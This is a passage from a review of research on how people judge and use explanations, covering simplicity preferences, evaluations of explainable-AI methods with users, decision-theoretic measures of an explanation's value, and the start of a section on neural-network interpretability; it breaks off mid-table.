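Johnson and colleagues argue that people weigh two considerations that often conflict. An explanation's prior probability is how likely its causes were before anyone saw the evidence. Its fit is how likely the evidence would be if those causes were present. For a simple explanation *S*, a complex one *C* and evidence *E*, Bayes' theorem combines the two:

P(*S* | *E*) / P(*C* | *E*) = [P(*S*) / P(*C*)] × [P(*E* | *S*) / P(*E* | *C*)]

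Their example is a plane crash. Suppose a plane's landing system, wings and engine each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The simple explanation is that the landing system failed. The complex one is that the wings and engine both failed, which has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000,000. If a crash would be certain in both cases, the two explanations fit the crash equally well, and the simple one is 1,000 times as probable.

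Now suppose that black smoke came from the engine before the crash. If the landing system had failed, there would be only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both the smoke and the crash, whereas the double failure would certainly produce both. The odds of the simple explanation against the complex one become 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10, so the complex explanation is now ten times as probable.

People rarely have numbers for an explanation's prior probability or its fit with the evidence. Johnson and colleagues propose that people estimate both roughly from the number of causes, taking fewer causes as a sign of a higher prior probability and more causes as a sign of a better fit. To test this, the researchers described elves with invented diseases and gave no probabilities. One group of 34 people judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease that causes both symptoms or two diseases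 that cause one each. Their average answer was −2.19, in favour of the single disease. Another 37 people judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms. Their average was 1.41, in favour of the pair, although nothing in the description suggested that two diseases would produce the symptoms more reliably than one.

If every disease always causes its symptoms, neither explanation can fit better, so people should favour the simple one most strongly. The 66 people who diagnosed the alien also judged three cases in which the diseases caused their symptoms only some of the time:

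| Each disease of the pair causes its symptom | The single disease causes both symptoms | Average preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of the time | 100% of the time | −3.81 |
| 90% | 80% | −3.00 |
| 80% | 65% | −2.50 |
| 70% | 50% | −2.48 |

Johnson and colleagues chose the percentages so that both explanations fit the symptoms equally well. For example, two diseases that each cause their symptom 90% of the time produce both symptoms about 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), matching the single disease. People still favoured the single disease less once there was any uncertainty.

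Participants may simply have compared the percentages on the page, which are higher for the pair in the last three rows. Johnson and colleagues reject this possibility because the preference fell most between the first and second rows. But the gap between the percentages also grew most there, by ten points, compared with five points for each later row. The only clear evidence against this strategy is that the preference stayed the same between the last two rows, although the gap still grew.

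Subject matter also affected the preference. In another study, 390 people chose between one cause and two for a range of invented cases, with negative scores favouring one cause. When causes always produced their effects, the average was −2.76 for physical cases, such as odd patterns in ultraviolet waves, and −1.81 for social ones, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people expect social events to have more causes. But people still favoured a single cause for social cases on average, so this expectation can explain a weaker preference for simplicity better than it can explain why people liked the longer answers about China.

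The preference for simple explanations also seems to depend on how causes connect to effects. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference was strongest when people could explain two separate effects with either one cause or two, as in the alien task. It was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation.

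### Matching the event

Lim and Oppenheimer offer another way to reconcile the findings. They propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. An alien with two symptoms is a fairly simple event and China's population is a complex one, so both earlier results could be right.

They tested this with four short stories, including one about a university having a great year. The simple version gave one piece of good news, such as the university's first appearance in a top-twenty ranking, while the complex version gave three. On a nine-point scale, 286 people predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be. Their ratings averaged 5.59 for the complex stories and 4.95 for the simple ones.

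Longer stories might just lead people to expect longer explanations. In a later study, Lim and Oppenheimer therefore gave 253 people stories that each had two details, either both good, both bad or one of each. People expected the mixed stories to need more complex explanations (5.67 against 5.15).

Another 201 people wrote their own explanations. They wrote more words for complex stories than for simple ones (30.9 against 26.4), and independent raters judged those explanations more complex. But the number of causes barely changed (1.29 against 1.26), so people had mostly said more about the same causes.

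Only one of the four studies measured readers' satisfaction with explanations. In it, 523 people rated a selection of the written explanations. Each extra point of complexity, on the raters' ten-point scale, increased satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex stories and by 0.24 points for simple ones. Satisfaction rose even for simple stories, where it should have fallen if people wanted explanations to match the events in complexity. This suggests that people like fuller explanations in general, especially when there is more to explain.

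Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the explanations also differed in quality. Some of the simplest may have been careless one-line answers, which would disappoint a reader whatever event they explained. The study also doesn't settle the dispute over the alien, because its explanations differed in how much they said about causes, while the diagnoses differed in how many causes they named. A person could consistently prefer one cause to two and still want a detailed account of that cause.

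### Causes an explanation doesn't mention

An explanation that names one cause may leave open whether others were present, or it may imply that they were absent. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo point out in *Inside Ockham's Razor* that the choice between these readings can change which explanation is more probable.

One of their examples is a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction makes it skip hours. Suppose each fault is present in 80% of the museum's clocks, independently of the others. Since the faults always cause their problems, the two explanations fit equally well and only their prior probabilities matter:

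| How the reader treats other faults | Spring-plugs | Gears and winding | More probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves them open | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | Spring-plugs, by 5 to 4 |
| Takes them to be absent | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% | Gears and winding, by 4 to 1 |

When faults are common, a clock with only one fault is unusual. But if each fault occurs in only 20% of clocks, the simple explanation is more likely on either reading.

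Vrantsidis and Lombrozo removed the ambiguity by stating which faults were absent, as in "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)". In their first study, 291 people compared explanations of this kind, and some of them judged which was more likely to have caused the problems. This group favoured the simple explanation by 1.84 points out of 5 when faults were rare, and still by 1.13 points when faults were common. Of the 96 people in the group whose answers Vrantsidis and Lombrozo could classify, 43% favoured the simple explanation throughout, while only 14% switched to the complex one when faults were common.

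These people may have ignored the absent faults, or they may just have liked simple explanations. To find out, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo made the absences harder to ignore. In one story, a large machine takes four ounces of oil to refill, two smaller ones take two ounces each, and exactly four ounces are missing from the storeroom. Refilling all three would have used eight ounces, so the reader has to consider which machines were not refilled. Changes like this weakened the unjustified preference for simple explanations, which suggests that people had been overlooking the absences.

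The preference for simple explanations could mislead someone who has to repair the clock. If each fault occurs in 80% of clocks, a clock with both problems has a 55% chance of having all three faults and only a 3.4% chance of having misplaced spring-plugs alone. A repairer who acted on the simple explanation and fixed only the spring-plugs would therefore almost always leave the clock broken.

### Directions to a hidden treasure

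In the experiments on aliens, population and clocks, people judged explanations without having to use them. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, measured both how people rated explanations and how they used them. Fifty people saw 24 dungeon maps and wrote a message for each one to guide a partner to a hidden treasure. The writers could see the whole map, but the partner would see only the area nearby. The 1,200 messages averaged about 21 words. Some described where the treasure was ("top-left corner"), some listed moves ("go up twice"), and many did both.

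A computer model then scored each message by simulating someone who tried to follow it:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, translates the message into a rough program that suggests moves and marks which parts of the map look promising.
2. A simulated traveller who can see only the nearby squares uses the program to look for the treasure.
3. If the program is unusable or keeps leading to dead ends, the traveller asks for a new translation.
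4. After several attempts, the model calculates the message's score, *U* = −*αR* − *βL* + *γS*.

Here *R* is the average number of translations the traveller asked for, *L* is the length of the shortest successful path, and *S* is the share of attempts that reached the treasure. The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each part counts. A message scores well if the traveller can follow it reliably and quickly without having to reinterpret it.

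Zhou and colleagues used the scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad message for each map. Fifty people rated these messages for helpfulness. Another 50 looked for the treasure with no message, and 150 more looked for it with one message per map.

Overall, the messages with higher ratings also improved performance more. Each increase in message quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, raised the rating by about 18 points and shortened the path by about 3.7 steps. People with any message took about 7.7 fewer steps than people without one.

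However, the agreement is between averages for three broad groups of messages. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the messages with the highest individual ratings led to the shortest paths. Better messages consistently earned higher ratings, but how much they shortened the path varied between maps.

Unlike the people who used the messages, the raters could also see the whole map. They could check that "go up twice" avoided a wall, while someone in the dungeon would have to try it. The ratings therefore show that informed observers can recognise helpful directions, but not that people in the dungeon could have picked them out before setting off. In the circuit study described earlier, language models gave high ratings to explanations that did not measurably help people learn.

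### What people liked in a message

The model's score predicted helpfulness ratings far better than word count, which had no clear effect. Moving from the lowest score on a map to the highest raised the predicted rating by 38 points. People seem to have cared more about whether someone could follow a message than about whether it was short. Of the score's three parts, the number of translations and the success rate contributed more to the prediction than path length did.

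The comparison favours the model, because Zhou and colleagues chose messages with high, middling and low scores but did not choose them to vary in length. Length therefore had less chance to predict anything.

People who received a list of moves took 25.1 steps on average, compared with 33.8 for people who didn't. Messages that gave both moves and a location got an average rating of 64, moves alone got 62, and a location alone got 25. On the harder maps, ratings fell for messages with moves alone but held up for messages with both. This makes sense, since someone who loses count of her steps can recover if she knows the treasure is in the top-left corner. Zhou and colleagues report this pattern only for ratings, so we don't yet know whether adding a location also helps people more on harder maps.

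The writers seemed to adjust their messages to the difficulty of the map. Message length had almost no correlation with the distance to the treasure (0.08), but a strong one with how much of the map consisted of corridors and dead ends (0.73). This resembles the complexity matching that Lim and Oppenheimer describe and suggests a practical reason for it. A more detailed message is worth writing when a wrong turn into a dead end wastes many steps, but less so on an open map, where a traveller who goes wrong can easily find another way.

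Ratings and the simulated traveller sometimes disagreed. Messages that people rated highly but the traveller often failed to follow averaged 35 words, and 60% gave exact numbers of steps. Messages with the opposite pattern averaged 17 words, and 16% gave exact numbers. Raters may have taken precise instructions as a sign of care, but one miscounted step can throw off every step after it, at least for the simulated traveller. Human navigators may cope better, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare how well people followed the two kinds of message.

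A direct test would have navigators rate each message before they set off and again when they arrive. If their first ratings predicted how many steps they took, people could recognise useful directions without seeing the map. If only the second ratings predicted this, people would need to try directions before they could judge them.

### Weather and illegal fishing

People who receive explanations from software may also want some kinds of detail and not others. In *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024), 123 online workers and five industry experts judged explanations from Consensus, a program that reasons by logical rules. The explanations were for conclusions about the weather and about ships at sea, such as that a vessel was fishing illegally. Consensus records every step of its reasoning, so the full record is too complicated for most users. Blom and colleagues wrote three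 rules that each removed one kind of information, and applied them in turn to produce shorter and shorter explanations.

Participants generally preferred the more complex explanations, but only after the first rule removed the low-level logical steps. They were more satisfied when the remaining causes fitted together well. They gave lower ratings to explanations that included common knowledge or background facts they considered unnecessary. The experts did not need the background facts.

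Blom and colleagues measured only preference and satisfaction, so the study can't show whether the preferred explanations would help anyone with a task such as spotting a false accusation against a fishing boat. The background facts include the boundaries of each country's fishing waters. An expert who already knows the boundaries might reasonably want to leave them out of an explanation. But if the program had a boundary wrong, she would need to see the one it used in order to find the mistake.

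## Testing explanations with people, on simple and realistic tasks

Researchers have to test what people do with explanations to find out which ones help, because ratings show only which ones people like. A test can use the real task or a much simpler one, and different explanations may work best on each.

### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations into three levels, and researchers still use their scheme:

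- In application-grounded evaluation, people who do a job carry out their real task with the explanation. For example, radiologists might diagnose patients from scans.
- In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting what a program will answer.
- In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody uses the explanation. Researchers calculate one of its properties, such as its length or how often a simplified copy of a model gives the same answer as the model.

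*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports that calculated scores take the fewest resources and dominate the field. It cites a review in which 97% of papers said that explanations serve users, although most had not tested their explanations with users. A bad explanation can also score highly. In other experiments the paper cites, methods that explain a model with rules missed some relevant features as the number of features grew.

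A study can involve people and still not test whether explanations are useful. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people looked at photographs of animals and picked the best of up to six highlighted versions. One method earned 1,045 points, ahead of two others with 763 and 643. The survey used familiar animals, such as pandas and zebras, so that everyone could judge the highlights. But someone who recognises a panda doesn't need help identifying it, so the survey could only measure which highlights people liked.

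### Plates of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a real decision. Both used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated program that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The program was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Either explanation could expose a mistake. For example, the "similar" plates showed that the program had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

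In the proxy task, 183 online workers saw the true answer and an explanation, and predicted what the program would say. In the decision task, 102 online workers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the program's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only its answer and 18 had no help. Everyone who saw explanations saw each kind for half of the plates.

| Measure | Predicting the program, similar plates | Predicting the program, ingredients | Judging the food, similar plates | Judging the food, ingredients |
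| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the program made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the program's answers preferred the similar plates, while people who judged the food preferred the ingredients. The proxy task also did not show that similar plates would help people catch the program's mistakes. Overall accuracy at predicting the program's answers was 64% with both explanations, but people who judged the food were 15 percentage points more accurate with similar plates when the program was wrong (*p* = .01). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

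They conclude that neither proxy tasks nor ratings reliably predict how people will perform. Ratings from the decision task were more misleading than those from the proxy task, because people preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching mistakes. In the proxy task, people happened to prefer the better explanation.

The two explanations may have tied in the proxy task partly because the test was weak. Participants could see the true answer and the program was usually right, so they could have scored about 75% by always predicting that the program would give that answer. They scored 64%, so many probably didn't understand the program well with either explanation.

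Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the preferences differed because a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skim it. They also asked 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made these people study them too. If so, thinking aloud may not show researchers how people normally behave.

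The decision task provides weaker evidence that explanations help at all. People were right 74% of the time with an explanation and 68% with only the program's answer (*p* = .02). But only 19 people saw the answer alone, and the test treated each person's 24 judgements as if they came from 24 different people.

### What a realistic task changes

Predicting a program and making a decision differ in what people pay attention to. A workplace differs from most experiments in other ways too, and researchers have tested some of these more than others:

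- The stakes are higher. In the maze studies, a larger bonus made people accept fewer wrong answers, but 50 cents is a poor stand-in for a patient's health.
- The people know more. Knowledge seems to help in some tasks and hinder in others, and researchers have rarely separated it from other differences between groups.
- Time is short. Time limits sharply reduced accuracy in pilot tests of the alien rules, but those tests had no group without an explanation, so they can't show whether a deadline makes explanations less useful.
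- The system makes fewer mistakes. Experimenters often use a system that is wrong on a fifth or more of its answers, since they need mistakes for people to catch.
- The right answer is less clear. The biography study gives moderate evidence that highlights stop helping as cases become more ambiguous.
- Other help is available. An employee can look up a record or ask a colleague, while most experiments offer an explanation or nothing.

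The effect of the program's error rate can be estimated from the nutrition study. When the program was wrong, people were 15 percentage points more accurate with similar plates than with ingredients. When it was right, they were 3 points less accurate (78% against 81%), although that difference could easily be chance. If both differences held at other error rates, similar plates would give better overall accuracy only if the program were wrong more than one time in six. If it were wrong 2% of the time, accuracy would be about 2.6 points higher with the list of ingredients. The calculation ignores the possibility that people might grow less watchful if mistakes were rare.

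An experiment based on matching papers to reviewers shows why it matters what explanations are compared with. Academic conferences use software to shortlist reviewers for each submitted paper, and an organiser then picks one, usually in a hurry. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a simplified version in which lay people matched a summary to one of several articles. Most of those who saw highlights from common explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, the highlights missed a phrase about rising river levels that distinguished the right article from the others.

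The researchers also tried highlighting passages that resembled the summary, whether or not those passages had influenced the model. People who saw these highlights did better than both other groups. The researchers would have missed this result if they had only compared showing explanations of the model with showing no explanation.

### Fraud analysts and factory workers

Chen and Talwalkar also describe a study in which professional analysts who look for fraud in online purchases reviewed past transactions whose outcomes were already known. The analysts saw the details of each purchase and a model's score, sometimes with an explanation from one of three feature-attribution methods. None of the methods improved their decisions compared with seeing the score without an explanation. Chen and Talwalkar don't say how many analysts took part or how precise the comparison was, so the study may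 have missed a small benefit.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports the opposite result, also with professionals doing real tasks. In a manufacturing experiment, the median error rate among people who saw an AI's answers with explanations was a fifth of the rate among people who saw only the answers. How much this matters in practice depends on the actual rates, since the drop could be from 10% to 2% or from 1% to 0.2%. The median also doesn't show whether a few people did much worse.

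The contrast may come from how easily each group could check an answer. When an explanation points to a suspected fault on a product, a factory worker can look at that spot and use her knowledge of faults to judge it. An analyst who is told that the time of a purchase raised its score still can't see whether the cardholder made the purchase. The two studies also used different AI systems, tasks and measures, so this is only a plausible reading. Testing real workers on real tasks doesn't settle whether explanations help in general.

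### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a four-year programme on explainable AI that began in 2017. The programme aimed to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems, according to the retrospective *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Slides about the programme from July 2021, on the National Academies website, summarise user studies with 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them supervised.

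According to the slides, users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only if the task was "difficult enough that the AI explanation helps". This makes sense for easy tasks, because if people are right 97% of the time without help, an explanation can add at most three percentage points.

The lesson is nearly circular, though, because it gives no way to tell in advance whether a task is difficult enough. It also doesn't cover tasks that are too difficult for people to judge the explanation, as the most ambiguous biographies seem to have been.

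### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an early one of 44 studies from nine papers. People performed better with an AI and an explanation than alone, but not significantly better than with the AI's output by itself. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a much larger one with 370 effect sizes, each of which measures one comparison. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reports that the larger analysis also found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

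The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. It covered only generative AI, such as language models, so it left out the simple classifiers used in many earlier experiments on explanations.

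People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52).

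Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for moderators, meaning features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects:

- People gained more from AI when the AI alone was better at the task than people alone (*p* = .007).
- They gained more when they divided the work with the AI, for example by handling different parts of it (*p* = .005). Dividing the work was also linked to better results relative to the better of the two alone (*p* = .031).
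- They gained more when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = .002).
- Crowd workers gained less than other participants (*p* < .001).

The third finding compares experiments in which the AI gave explanations with other experiments in which it didn't, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier meta-analyses. The experiments with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks. In addition, the finding is about the gain over people working alone. Explanations could increase that gain just by making people accept more answers from a strong AI, as seems to have happened with the used cars. To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment needs a group that sees the same AI's answers without the explanation.

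Vaccaro and colleagues call the moderator results exploratory and did not correct them for multiple comparisons. Smaller experiments also tended to show larger gains from AI, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes. The automated extraction seems reasonably sound so far, though the human checks were small. A separate AI auditor found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers.

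The results for crowd workers matter because so much of the other evidence comes from them. Crowd workers may gain less than employees would from the same AI, but this comparison doesn't show whether they also gain less from an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues also don't discuss task difficulty as a moderator.

### Choosing what to measure

Whether a measure is good depends on the intended use. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compares several measures for agents that act over many steps. Its running example is a small game world in which an agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons.

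| What people do | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the agent's next action | Works in most worlds and is easy to score | Can be easy to guess and reveals little about long plans |
| Identify its overall goal | Still works when the world varies | Requires training several agents with different goals |
| Identify its next subgoal | Suits long plans | Nobody agrees on what counts as a subgoal |
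| Say what change would alter its action | Works in most worlds and is easy to score | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| Complete a task with the agent | Usually easy to score | People may succeed without the explanation |
| Avoid getting in the agent's way | Matters in real teams | Hard to measure |

Each measure also rules out some explanations. "The soldier will go north to protect the farmer" may be the most useful thing to tell a teammate, but it gives away the answer if the test is to predict the soldier's next move. A counterfactual explanation likewise gives away what change would alter the action. Testing people on subgoals avoids both problems, but researchers have to label the subgoals by hand.

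Researchers can also record how long people take, although times vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The paper recommends that every study include a group that sees no explanation, to show which answers people could guess. This group could instead see a plain description of the agent's next action, which would show whether people gain anything from being told the reasons for it.

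Ratings are still useful alongside these measures. If people feel confident but predict badly, the explanation may have misled them. People may also refuse to use an explanation they dislike, however well it works.

### The most an explanation could be worth

A gain of three points may be disappointing in one task and nearly the maximum in another. *Explanations are a Means to an End* offers a way to tell, using decision theory. The researcher first specifies the possible states of the world *s*, the actions *a* that a person can take, and a score *u*(*a*, *s*) for each combination. An ideal decision-maker who knows only how common each state is would get an average score of

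*R*₀ = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where E means the average over possible states. If she also sees the facts *x* of each case and uses them perfectly, her average score is

*R*ₓ = E[max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]]

The difference, *R*ₓ − *R*₀, is the most that anyone could gain from the facts. The paper calls it the theoretic value of explanation, although it doesn't depend on any particular explanation.

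Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while doing nothing scores 0.5. These scores follow the paper's example, but the other numbers are invented. Forty per cent of patients have the disease. Half of all scans show a shadow, and 70% of patients with a shadow have the disease, as do 10% of those without one.

An ideal doctor who never saw the scans would order no biopsies and score 0.5. One who used the scans perfectly would order a biopsy whenever there was a shadow and score 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60. The theoretic value is therefore 0.10.

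Real doctors already get some of this value. Suppose that, without explanations, they order a biopsy for 80% of patients with a shadow and 20% of those without. Their average score is 0.54, which leaves at most 0.06 for an explanation to add. The paper calls this remainder the human-complementary value. (It calculates the baseline by asking how well an ideal decision-maker could do from the doctors' decisions alone, which here is also 0.54.)

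If a program then highlights the shadows and the figures improve to 90% and 10%, the average score rises to 0.57. This gain of 0.03, half of what was available, is the behavioural value of the explanation. Its usefulness is that value minus a penalty for the doctors' reading time.

The paper also proves that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation that a program calculates from facts she already has. The highlight adds no information to the scan, so it can help only because real doctors miss things. Its value depends on how far they fall short of the ideal.

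This puts the two kinds of difficulty in the same terms. When a task takes a lot of effort, people leave much of the available value unused, so an explanation could help them recover a lot of it. When the facts support several answers equally well, even perfect use of them adds little to *R*₀, and no explanation of those facts can change that. The method needs a true state to score against, so it can't deal with another kind of ambiguity, where nobody can say what the right answer is.

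The paper applies this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They did poorly without explanations, capturing only about a fifth of the available value, and explanations helped:

- Heat maps of the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 points (interval 7 to 13).
- Similar reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11).
- Heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

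In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured, and the changes in accuracy ranged from −2 points to 1 point.

The framework explains the difference between the tasks, but only after both results were known. If random highlights add 7 points, much of the 10-point gain from real ones may not depend on which words they mark. Researchers could routinely include a sham explanation for comparison, as drug trials include a placebo.

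The same approach can guide the design of an explanation. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested a version of feature attribution that scores each fact both by what it reveals about the true outcome and by its effect on the AI's prediction. People performed better with it than with an existing method, but the paper calls for tests in real workplaces.

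*Explanations are a Means to an End* also disputes Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help with decisions only if people can use them to verify the answer. For example, a paediatrician can't use a warning that a model is often wrong about children to verify a particular diagnosis, but the warning may prompt her to rely on something she noticed when she examined the patient and that the model had no information about.

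### Testing whether complexity matters

To find out whether explanations help more on hard tasks, researchers need to vary both the explanation and the difficulty. The simplest design has four groups, with an easy or hard task and with or without an explanation. Suppose the average scores are:

| Task | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 80% | 82.5% | 2.5 points |
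| Hard | 60% | 67.5% | 7.5 points |

The average gain from the explanation is 5 points. The interaction, which measures how much the gain depends on difficulty, is 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. Researchers have to test this difference directly because, as with the radiologists and non-specialists, two gains don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other is not.

Interactions are hard to detect because their estimates combine the errors of all four groups at full weight. Suppose *N* people are split equally between the groups, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of *σ*. Each group has *N*/4 people, so the variance of its average is *σ*² / (*N*/4) = 4*σ*²/*N*. Whether we add or subtract independent averages, their variances add up.

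The average gain is half the sum of the two gains. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so its variance is

¼ × (4 × 4*σ*²/*N*) = 4*σ*²/*N*

The interaction is one gain minus the other, without the halving, so its variance is

4 × 4*σ*²/*N* = 16*σ*²/*N*

The standard errors are the square roots of these variances, 2*σ*/√*N* for the average gain and 4*σ*/√*N* for the interaction. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the average gain takes four times as many people.

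If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment needs about 125 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 500 to detect an interaction of 5 points and about 2,000 for one of 2.5 points.

A study needs fewer people if the explanation helps only on hard tasks. With a gain of 10 points on the hard task and none on the easy one, the average gain is still 5 points, but the interaction (the difference between the two gains) is 10, so 125 people are enough to detect both. Researchers can also have each person do both tasks with and without explanations, which removes lasting differences in ability from the comparison. But people may then use what they learned from an explanation on the questions without one.

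Whether an explanation helps more on easy or hard tasks can also depend on how researchers measure improvement. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on an easy task and from 50% to 60% on a hard one. The gain in percentage points is larger on the hard task, but the explanation removed half the errors on the easy task and only a fifth on the hard one. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the data, based on how serious a mistake would be.

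Testing for a cognitive window also takes at least three levels of difficulty. If an explanation adds nothing on an easy task, 10 points on a medium one and nothing on a very hard one, an experiment that compares only the extremes will find no effect of difficulty. The AI's accuracy should stay the same across levels, because if it makes more mistakes on harder cases, the benefit of accepting its advice changes too.

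### What simple tasks are good for

An experiment of this kind would be difficult to run in a hospital. Researchers can enlarge a maze without changing anything else, but a harder medical case usually differs from an easier one in many ways. To count how often people accept wrong answers, researchers also need to know the right ones, as they do in a maze. In some jobs, nobody ever learns the right answer. A company that rejects an applicant, for example, doesn't find out how well she would have done.

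Realistic studies can also be hard to organise. The fraud analysts, for example, had to leave their normal work to take part. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* accepts toy worlds as a necessary first step, but urges the field to move towards more realistic ones.

Chen and Talwalkar propose a first step that takes even fewer resources. They train a model to do the user's job using what the user would see, such as a transaction, its score and an explanation. If the model catches no more fraud with the explanation than without it, researchers might drop that explanation before recruiting anyone. On the fraud task, their results agreed with those from the analysts.

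But this screening could reject explanations that would help people. Highlighting can't help a model that already makes full use of a transaction's details, just as the highlighted shadow didn't help the ideal doctor. The same highlighting might still help a tired analyst notice a detail she would have missed.

A simplified test can also keep the real decision and simplify everything else. Buçinca and colleagues paid online workers $2 to predict the program's output and $5 to judge the food. Both tasks used the same photographs, but only the food-judging task showed which explanation helped people catch mistakes.

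## Testing explanations of a neural network's internals

Researchers also explain neural networks by describing what happens inside them, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. These explanations are usually for other researchers, who may want to predict what a network will do in a new situation, repair it, or search it for hidden flaws before release.

A circuit is a set of a network's components that researchers say carry out a task together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that continues repeated sequences. After the letters A B C A B, it predicts C. One component copies each letter's identity to the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. At the last B, a second component finds the position with that record and predicts the letter there, which is C.

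Single neurons can be hard to describe because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of activity patterns and represents the first network's activity at each moment as a combination of a few of them. These patterns are called features, although in feature attribution the word means a part of the input. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" as an example of the short descriptions that researchers attach to neurons and features.

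### Predicting when a feature is active

A good description should let someone predict which inputs will activate a feature. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues introduced an automatic test of this for the neurons of a language model:

1. Collect the passages of text that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Have a language model describe what the passages have in common.
3. Give a language model only the description and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activity at each word.
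4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. A neuron may score low because it has no simple description, because the description given is poor, or because the predicting model misapplied it, and the score doesn't show which. A high score is also ambiguous, because the predicting model may be good at guessing patterns from a vague description.

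Studies with people have often used an easier test, in which raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits them. This test can't detect a description that is too broad. Suppose a collection of 1,000 images includes 100 images of animals, 20 of which show dogs, and a neuron is active only for the dogs. The description "animals" fits all 20 images that activate the neuron. But its correlation with the neuron's activity over the whole collection is only 0.43, because the neuron is inactive for the other 80 images of animals.

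Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had people test descriptions against the full range of a neuron's activity. They picked 100 random neurons in each of two image-recognition networks and described each neuron with five methods. For each description, online workers marked which of 90 images showed the concept, with two workers per image. Most concepts are so rare that 90 random images might not include any examples, so the researchers favoured images that activated the neuron and that an image model predicted would show the concept. They then corrected for this selection when calculating the correlation between the workers' marks and the neuron's activity.

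Workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a lot for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two workers both mark it, the chance that it is really there is

0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 31%

The researchers first weighted the ratings this way. In a second analysis, they replaced the fixed 1% with the image model's estimate for each image. The table shows the correlations from the first analysis and the average correlation across both analyses and both networks.

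| Method | How it produces a description | First network | Second network | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
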